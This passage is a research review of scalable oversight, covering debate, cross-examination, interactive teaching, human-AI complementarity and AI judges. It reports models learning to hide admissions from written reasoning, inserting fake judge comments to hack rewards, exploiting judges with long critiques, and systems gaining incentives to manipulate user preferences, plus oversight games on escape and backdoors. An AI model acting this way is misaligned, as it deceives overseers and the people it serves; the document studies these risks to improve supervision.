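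Step feedback could also make written reasoning less informative. Suppose the bridge model writes in one step that it will leave out page 140 because the client wants approval, and a rater marks the step as wrong. Training can then stop the model from leaving out the page, or only stop it from saying so. If raters still approve of summaries that leave out page 140, the model can get full marks by dropping only the admission. The reasoning then looks better, but people have lost their best evidence of why the model gave its answer. The risk is smaller in arithmetic, where raters can see a wrong step whatever the motive for it.

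Written reasoning can be a poor guide even without this kind of training. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if an observer can use it to detect the behaviour they are looking for.

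In one study, three models looked for security flaws in computer code. A jury of other AI models then assessed their analyses, using the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. People had judged 34 of the analyses incorrect, but the jury called only four of those incorrect. For example, the jury unanimously accepted a claim that a hidden end-of-text marker would make a program reserve too little memory. This could not happen because all the functions involved stop at the same marker, and two people who reviewed the analysis rejected it. For one model's analyses, the two people's verdicts agreed at 0.56 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, while the jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15.

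Li and colleagues did not reward any model for its reasoning, so their results do not measure how much harm such rewards do. The results do suggest that seeing each step helps an observer little if they cannot tell a sound step from one that is only plausible.

### Judges who ask questions

Khan and colleagues tested whether judges are more accurate when they can ask questions during a debate, using stories that the judges had not read. Passive judges read the finished transcript of a three-round debate. Active judges could comment or ask a question between rounds, and both debaters saw what they wrote. The two groups were equally accurate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. With about 240 judgements in each condition, the experiment could have missed a difference of five percentage points, but probably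 not one of ten.

Consultancy requires questions, so in the passive version GPT-4-Turbo asked them and a person only read the conversation. Active and passive judges again did not differ significantly. This comparison is cleaner than the debate one because both groups read answers to questions, but only the active judges chose the questions.

The judges' mistakes suggest why asking questions helped so little. In 74 per cent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Judges asked for quotations that contradicted the adviser's answer, but an honest adviser has none to give and a dishonest one hides them, so the judge gets much the same reply from both. When debate judges went wrong, the reason in 67 per cent of cases was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. A judge who has not read the story can ask for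 better quotations but does not know whether they exist.

Questioning may be more useful when it continues for longer. In consultancy, AI judges became more accurate as the number of rounds rose, because advisers with the wrong answer became less convincing. Khan and colleagues suspect that repeated questioning made the judges less inclined to go along with the adviser. Questions also had some benefit in the *Confirmation bias* experiment when there was no opponent, since some participants reached the right answer by getting the model to contradict itself. But in debates, every AI judge did worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters.

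### Moving the questions to the debaters

In early debate trials at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes and colleagues had people debate in free text and hired online workers as judges, who often read the transcripts as fast as they could. The researchers then switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

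The main problem was that dishonest debaters could avoid answering. In a debate about whether the water level changes when floating ice melts, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and added a new question. The judge soon lost track of which objections still needed a reply. Dishonest debaters could also break the problem down in a misleading way, then fill in the parts with claims that were each true.

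Barnes and colleagues changed the rules so that the judge no longer had to make debaters commit to a clear position. Both debaters present their arguments at the same time, in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater must either accept an objection, which then becomes part of their own argument, or contest it. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. This repeats until a single narrow dispute remains, and the debater the judge favors on that dispute wins the debate.

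Such short statements are often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited this. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each part is defensible, because the lower range includes 2, 3 and 5 and the upper one includes 5 and 7. But the total counts 5 twice. If the opponent challenges either part, the debater can say that 5 belongs in that range.

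Cross-examination prevents this evasion, because the opponent can ask saved copies of the debater which range contains 5 and quote any contradiction between their answers. The opponent can ask roughly ten times and show the judge only the most useful answer, so the judge spends almost no extra time. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions would be far too long for any judge to read.

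In cross-examination, the questions come from a debater who knows the subject and wants to expose the lie. Khan's results also favor this arrangement, since the judges gained nothing by adding their own questions when an informed opponent was already present. The best argument for a more active human is that in amplification the person decides how to break down the problem, so a dishonest system cannot impose a misleading breakdown. But if the person's own breakdown is misleading, no opponent has the job of objecting to it.

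### The human as a teacher

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have studied a closer relationship, in which a person watches the learner and responds to what it does. RLHF usually assumes that people have fixed preferences and that each rating is a noisy measure of them. Work on interactive teaching gives several reasons to doubt these assumptions.

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people trained an agent to play Tetris by giving positive or negative signals as it played. The agent learned to predict the signal for each action and chose the action it predicted would get the most positive one. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a human trainer. In the experiments for *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), trainers practised for about ten minutes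 and then trained the agent for about fifteen.

TAMER treats a human's signal as a comment on an action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would treat it as reward to accumulate. An agent that accumulates praise may learn to earn the same praise over and over. A robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, for example, could keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up. A TAMER agent considers only the next signal, so it has no incentive to set up such a loop. But TAMER still assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same signal, however the learner has behaved before.

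MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that this assumption is false. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and on the first two walks the dog behaved accordingly. On the third walk, every dog took the same detour around the green squares. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on the detour's first step averaged +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for dogs that had been alright and −10.8 for dogs that had been good.

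The workers seemed to be judging whether the dog had improved. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of what the learner usually does there. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares, and 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that usually takes the shortest safe route. The formula matches the workers' feedback only roughly. It gives a dog that always takes the detour zero for doing so, but the workers scolded that dog too.

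Good teachers praise an action less as it becomes routine. A system that assumes feedback is fixed may interpret less praise to mean that the action has become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case in which this could make a TAMER robot unlearn a behaviour. Their method, COACH, uses each signal to make an action more or less likely than it currently is, so the behaviour stays the same when the praise stops. They used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

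Comparing two outputs probably avoids much of this problem, because the rater judges each output against the other instead of against the model's record. A thumbs-up button gives less protection, because users who have got used to a better chatbot may reject a reply they would have praised a year earlier.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still assume that preferences are fixed but doubt that people's behaviour simply reveals them. In their model, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach the robot. For example, a person making coffee while a robot watches would teach it more by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare coffee is than by making the coffee as efficiently as possible.

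In one worked example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If there were no robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if they do that with the robot watching, it infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's, even though making one of each hides their slight preference for staples.

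Similarly, an RLHF rater who wants shorter answers may reject every long one, even when the long one is better, to teach the model this preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that rejection would count as a real preference for the worse answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their idea only in simulation, where demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than expert demonstrations did. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger versions of the game solvable and no longer required the human to be perfectly rational.

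A teacher who adapts to the learner can therefore convey more than a rater whose choices the system takes literally. But the system has to know that the person is teaching, and how, or it will misinterpret what the person does.

### What an active human costs

Teaching and questioning a model take more of a person's time than rating its outputs does. They also require the person to be there as the model works, whereas a rater can judge a batch of outputs days later. Both debate and amplification propose having a model imitate the person for most of the training, but good questions are probably harder to imitate than verdicts.

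The person's involvement can also make an answer worse. Khan's debaters had about 150 words per round, so a pointless question could use up a third of what each could say. Questions also reveal what the judge doubts. A dishonest debater who knows the judge is worried about wind can talk about wind and keep quiet about page 140.

Over a longer period, a system might change what the person wants. TAMER, COACH and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning all assume that the person's goal stays the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose preferences, beliefs and emotions can change, partly because of what the system does. The system then needs a rule for whether to count the ratings of the person's earlier or later self.

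One of their examples is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system maximises Bob's rating at each moment, three conspiracy theories earn it

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so it has a reason to convert him, although he would have objected at the start. Counting only Bob's original ratings removes that reason. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will go on showing him conspiracy theories and give him no chance to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot encourages unhealthy thoughts because its user approved of them when it was trained.

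"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences can change. Each either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that in many situations the system may do nothing. Carroll et al. still hope for acceptable compromises, since people help each other without having solved this problem.

These are formal arguments with invented numbers, so they show that a system can have an incentive to change people's preferences, but not how often systems do so. The danger is probably small when paid raters compare single replies, because the person who rates one reply may never rate the next. It is greater when training rewards a system for the later approval of someone who has worked with it for months. An engineer whose assistant keeps describing normal safety margins as wasteful may come to accept smaller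 ones, and then sincerely approve a bridge they would once have rejected. Shorter training interactions reduce this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues warn that they can create others.

### Separating interaction from information

If a judge who asks questions does better than one who only reads, the answers may have provided useful information, or choosing the questions may itself have helped. An experiment could separate these explanations with three groups of judges. The first group would question the debaters. Each judge in the second group would read the full transcript of one of these sessions, and so have the same information, before giving a separate verdict. The third group would read debates of the same length without any questions. Researchers would have to remove remarks such as "I'm leaning towards A" from the transcripts, because they would reveal the questioner's opinion.

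If the questioners did best, taking part would itself help, perhaps because people ask about what they personally do not understand. If the questioners and their readers did equally well, and both did better than the third group, the benefit would come from the information, so one skilled questioner could serve many judges. If the readers did better than the questioners, the debaters would probably be using the conversation to steer the person they were talking to.

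Khan's passive consultancy comes close to this design, but its judges read questions asked by an AI model instead of by another person. The new experiment would also need about 900 judgements per group, nearly four times as many as in Khan's study, to reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent.

The same design would work for amplification. One person would choose the subquestions, and another would work out an answer from only the subquestions and replies. If both did equally well, the person who splits a problem would not have to be the one who combines the results. To measure steering, researchers could ask everyone to rate a separate set of value judgements before the experiment, just after it and a month later. Researchers should also train the debaters on each group's verdicts, because a system that has never been rewarded for dodging questions may be much easier to question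 than one that has.

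## Whether AI help makes people better supervisors or can replace them

Developers can give people an AI assistant, or let an AI model do the judging, instead of asking people to do more. Researchers disagree about which to do because they see the person's role differently. Some treat the person as the authority and want AI to inform the person's verdict, as in recursive reward modelling. Others treat the person as one fallible source of judgements among several, useful only where a person is more likely to be right than an AI. Still others use an AI model instead of a person, as Anthropic did when judging harmfulness in Constitutional AI.

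These views imply different tests of AI help. When the AI assists a person whose judgment is treated as the authority, it succeeds if the person judges better with it than without it. When the person's judgment is combined with the AI's, the combination succeeds only if the two together judge better than the AI alone, since otherwise the developer could leave the person out. When the AI stands in for the person as judge, it succeeds if training on its verdicts produces a good model.

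### Critiques written by AI

The simplest kind of help is a list of possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. People wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary, alone or with up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt or edit.

With help, people listed about 50 per cent more flaws. They found fault with 78 per cent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 per cent without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. To check whether people were simply accepting bad criticisms, the researchers also had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. People found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The writers said that 71 per cent of the criticisms made with help were valid, compared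 with 73 per cent of those made without it, so the longer lists were almost as accurate.

The experiment did not test the model working alone, so it cannot show what the person added. When people had the model's help, most of the flaws they listed came from the model, and they edited only 15 per cent of the criticisms they adopted.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to find errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and rated the model's critiques, and CriticGPT learned from the ratings. In tests, it caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT did. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

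Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by deleting bad comments. Together, contractors and CriticGPT invented fewer bugs and made fewer petty complaints than CriticGPT alone, so they found more of the real problems for a given number of false complaints. Whether they did better than CriticGPT alone therefore depends on how much harm a false complaint does.

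CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. When it flagged such an answer, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases. Second raters without a critique gave similarly poor ratings to 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison is uneven because only the flagged answers came with a critique, but it suggests that raters miss many errors without AI help.

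McAleese and colleagues warn that an AI critic may remove some human biases and introduce others, which every rater who uses it would share.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, provides the best evidence that people and AI together can do better than the AI alone. People and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI, which could search the web, was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for their majority votes.

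The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of matching verdicts served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the majority of people 71.3 per cent. Using people's verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain is small because people judged only 15 per cent of the sentences:

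0.15 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off because it was among the best on these same sentences, which may exaggerate the gain slightly. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI.

They then tried nine kinds of help on sentences where the AI was unsure. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. People who saw only its search results and selected quotations were more accurate when the AI was right (79.3 per cent, against 71.3 without help) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0 per cent, against 61.5). Majority votes from people with this kind of help raised the combined accuracy to 91.3 per cent. For the bridge report, the equivalent would be an assistant that opens pages 12 and 140 without saying whether the design is safe.

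The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people gained practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Combining unaided people with the AI still worked and was 90.3 per cent accurate.

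The gains were smaller on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,586 questions that tested knowledge, reasoning, reading and the detection of deception. Combining people with the model GPT-5-mini according to confidence gave 69.3 per cent accuracy, against 68.9 per cent for the model alone. On the questions where the model was least confident, people were right 28.4 per cent of the time alone and 38.3 per cent when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, barely above the model's own 37.7 per cent. People improved mainly on questions the model had got right.

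Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into parts and give people the parts it was unsure about. This helped with fact-finding and reading, but not with detecting deception. The parts seemed to cover what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. Amplification can fail in the same way if nobody asks the subquestion that matters, although in this study a model chose the subquestions.

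### How much people and AI could add to each other

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) built the largest known test of this kind for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Its 3,957 items include judging whether a robot's plan is unsafe, whether a model is lying and which of two replies a person preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Each item usually had three raters, and the researchers used their most common answer as the human committee's answer.

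The committees were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 65.3 per cent. They often failed on different items:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

*Complementarity* means that people and AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. Shi and colleagues measure the room for it with two quantities. Let H = 1 when the people are right and A = 1 when the AI is right, with 0 for wrong. The opportunity Ω is the share of items on which people could correct the AI, and the risk R is the share on which they would replace a right answer with a wrong one:

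Ω = P(H = 1, A = 0) = 12.7%

R = P(H = 0, A = 1) = 15.5%

A perfect selector would always pick a right answer if either source had one. Its accuracy would be

P(A = 1) + Ω = 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%

and its gain over the better source is the smaller of Ω and R, here 12.7 points. A real selector gains a point for each percentage point of Ω that it sends to people and loses one for each point of R. If it sent everything to people, it would score 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5 per cent, which is just the committees' accuracy.

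A second AI model would add less than people do. On the test items, someone who always picked the correct answer when either Sonnet or Google's Gemini gave it would be right 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 79 per cent when choosing between either model and people. The two models' errors were more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than people's errors were with a model's (about 0.41).

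These figures probably overstate the opportunity in supervision generally, because Shi and colleagues picked tasks that both people and models often get wrong. They dropped several tests of whether a model can catch sabotage because models already did too well on them.

Nobody yet knows how to build the selector. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence would rank one of its right answers above one of its wrong answers about 73 per cent of the time. For people, the level of agreement within the committee would do so 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

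### Why assisted people corrected fewer errors

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short explanation. In the other, Gemini split the item into subtasks, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the person.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall committee accuracy** | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
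| **Change where the model was right** | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| **Accuracy where the model was wrong** | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people became more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. Gemini was right on 63.4 per cent of the items and wrong on 36.6 per cent, so the overall change was

0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 ≈ 2 points

With help, people's answers moved closer to the model's. This raises average accuracy when the model is usually right, but it also removes the disagreements that make a second opinion useful. Someone who always chose the better answer between people's and Gemini's would have been right on 76.6 per cent of items before the help and about 71 per cent with it, even though people's own answers had improved.

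People often failed to recognise the right answer. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16 per cent on a dataset about people's preferences. They could not see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they were not just deferring to it. They may have chosen the same wrong answer for the same reasons as Sonnet.

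On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96 per cent of its own subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left none blank. People were mostly reviewing its work, so this is a poor test of amplification, in which the person decides how to split the question.

When people correct AI less often, the consequences for safety can be serious. Unaided committees correctly judged 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe robot plans. Their accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with subtasks, but accuracy on safe plans rose.

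The comparisons between conditions are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. The effects also varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on fact-finding. Still, Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed people an AI's reasoning and verdict, which makes it less likely that differences between the groups explain the whole result.

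| Study | What people gained | Did the pair beat the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Found 45% of hidden flaws instead of 27% | Not tested |
| McAleese and colleagues | Wrote more thorough critiques of code | Not on thoroughness, but with fewer false complaints |
| Jain and colleagues | More accurate with evidence, until they had more practice | Yes, 91.3% against 87.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 38.3% instead of 28.4% where the AI was unsure | Barely |
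| Shi and colleagues | Between −0.8 and +2.0 points overall | Not consistently |

### A weaker model in the judge's place

If people mostly adopt an assistant's answers, a developer may prefer to use an AI judge and save people's time. Experiments with AI judges usually pair a weaker judge with a stronger model, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps such a judge label answers as right or wrong, so that the labels could serve as rewards in training. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic then chose whether to agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the whole problem. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds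 of argument made no measurable difference.

On these three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two pairs. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts by one of the unsuccessful judges. Without a critic, it had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of them. With one, it had done so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

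*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports training on a judge's labels, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. The tasks were mathematics problems, and the judge was a small Gemini model. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well, and judge hacking is one form of it. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

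Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments to its solutions that posed as the judge's or a critic's. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments, and later almost all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

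In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned rewards for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic. Training on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak as training continued. This stability is more useful than the two-point gain, because a developer who lacks the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot tell when to stop training.

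But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players, and they acknowledge that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

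The judge in that experiment was only somewhat weaker than the model it supervised. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well oversight works as that gap grows. The researchers had AI models of varying ability play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving or escaping it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9 per cent of the available points.

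They then calculated the results of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the risk of failure builds up along the chain, as it does over the steps of an amplified answer. With the best number of steps for a 400-point gap, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
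|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These rates generally fall further as the gap widens. Debate's rate of 51.7 per cent is much higher than the others but almost no better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time. The debate game also gave a more hopeful result, as more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

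Engels and colleagues extrapolated the nested figures from single games and did not run the whole chain. They instructed the opponents to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might do it better. The numbers are rough, but they suggest that adding more AI judges to the chain can't alone make up for a large gap in ability.

### What AI judges show about people

One argument for taking these results seriously is that AI models may do the judging in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that developers could naturally use each generation of models to judge the next. If they do, experiments with AI judges test the arrangement that is actually used, and it matters less how well the judges imitate people. Even as originally proposed, debate and amplification use a model of the human for most of the training.

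AI judges also make some of the same mistakes as people. When Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model judge claims about COVID-19 and the climate, both became more accurate when a single consultant argued for the truth and much less accurate when it argued for a falsehood. Debate misled them less, especially the smaller model. People judging the COVID-19 claims were also misled more often by a single consultant than by a debate. The judges that stopped checking solutions after reading a critique resemble Shi's raters, who corrected fewer errors once they had seen a model's answers.

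The main argument against replacing human judges with AI is that people and models make different mistakes. In Shi's data, models shared more errors with each other than with people, so an AI judge may miss the mistakes that the supervised model makes. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's accuracy but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. People and AI judges may also fall for different tricks. A person would probably become suspicious of a solution containing the words "The judge is convinced", whereas the AI judge rewarded such solutions. But people get tired and skip tables, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn to exploit that instead.

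There are also reasons to keep people involved even if AI judges become more accurate. Jain and colleagues argue that human judgement is correct by definition on questions about what people want, and that AI cannot work out people's wishes in completely new situations without asking them. They add that a capable AI judge might sabotage the ratings. The first reason is strongest for value judgements, such as the choice between two transit systems. It matters little for the bridge, because people's preferences don't affect whether a pier can bear its load.

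Experiments with AI judges can show how models learn to exploit a judge during training and which rules slow this down. Using people at every step of these experiments would be far too expensive. But the accuracy of AI judges is much weaker evidence of how accurate people would be. A method that fails with AI judges could still work with human judges, and one that succeeds is worth testing with people.

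### Two tests that would narrow the disagreement

An assistant makes people better supervisors only if it helps them when the AI is wrong. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to work alone, with the AI's evidence, or with its evidence and verdict. Another group could record their own answers before seeing any help, which Shi and colleagues suggest to preserve independent judgement. The assistant would pass if people's accuracy rose on the items the AI got wrong and did not fall on the rest.

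To reliably detect a rise from 36 to 41 per cent in accuracy on AI errors, each group in the test would have to judge about 1,500 errors. Sonnet made roughly 1,370 on Shi's items, so an experiment of this size is realistic. Each item should also have the same number of raters in every group. In an early version of Shi's data, unaided committees on one dataset had about seven members and assisted ones about three. The larger committees had an advantage in voting, which made assistance look harmful when it was not.

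The items must include errors that the AI makes confidently, because people will never see those errors if the system sends them only the doubtful cases. In Jain's study, the AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people judged. The other 125 or so would have gone unchecked, however good the people were at judging.

A second experiment would compare people with AI stand-ins as judges of the same answers and debates. It would need to compare their individual errors as well as their average accuracy, because two judges can both be right 70 per cent of the time and be wrong about different things. Researchers would train a model against a stand-in judge and, at regular intervals, show the model's latest answers to new groups of people. If the answers that fooled the stand-in also fooled people, researchers could use cheap AI judges to find weaknesses in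 human supervision. If people rejected those answers, a developer could use occasional human verdicts to detect when the model had begun to exploit weaknesses that only the stand-in had.
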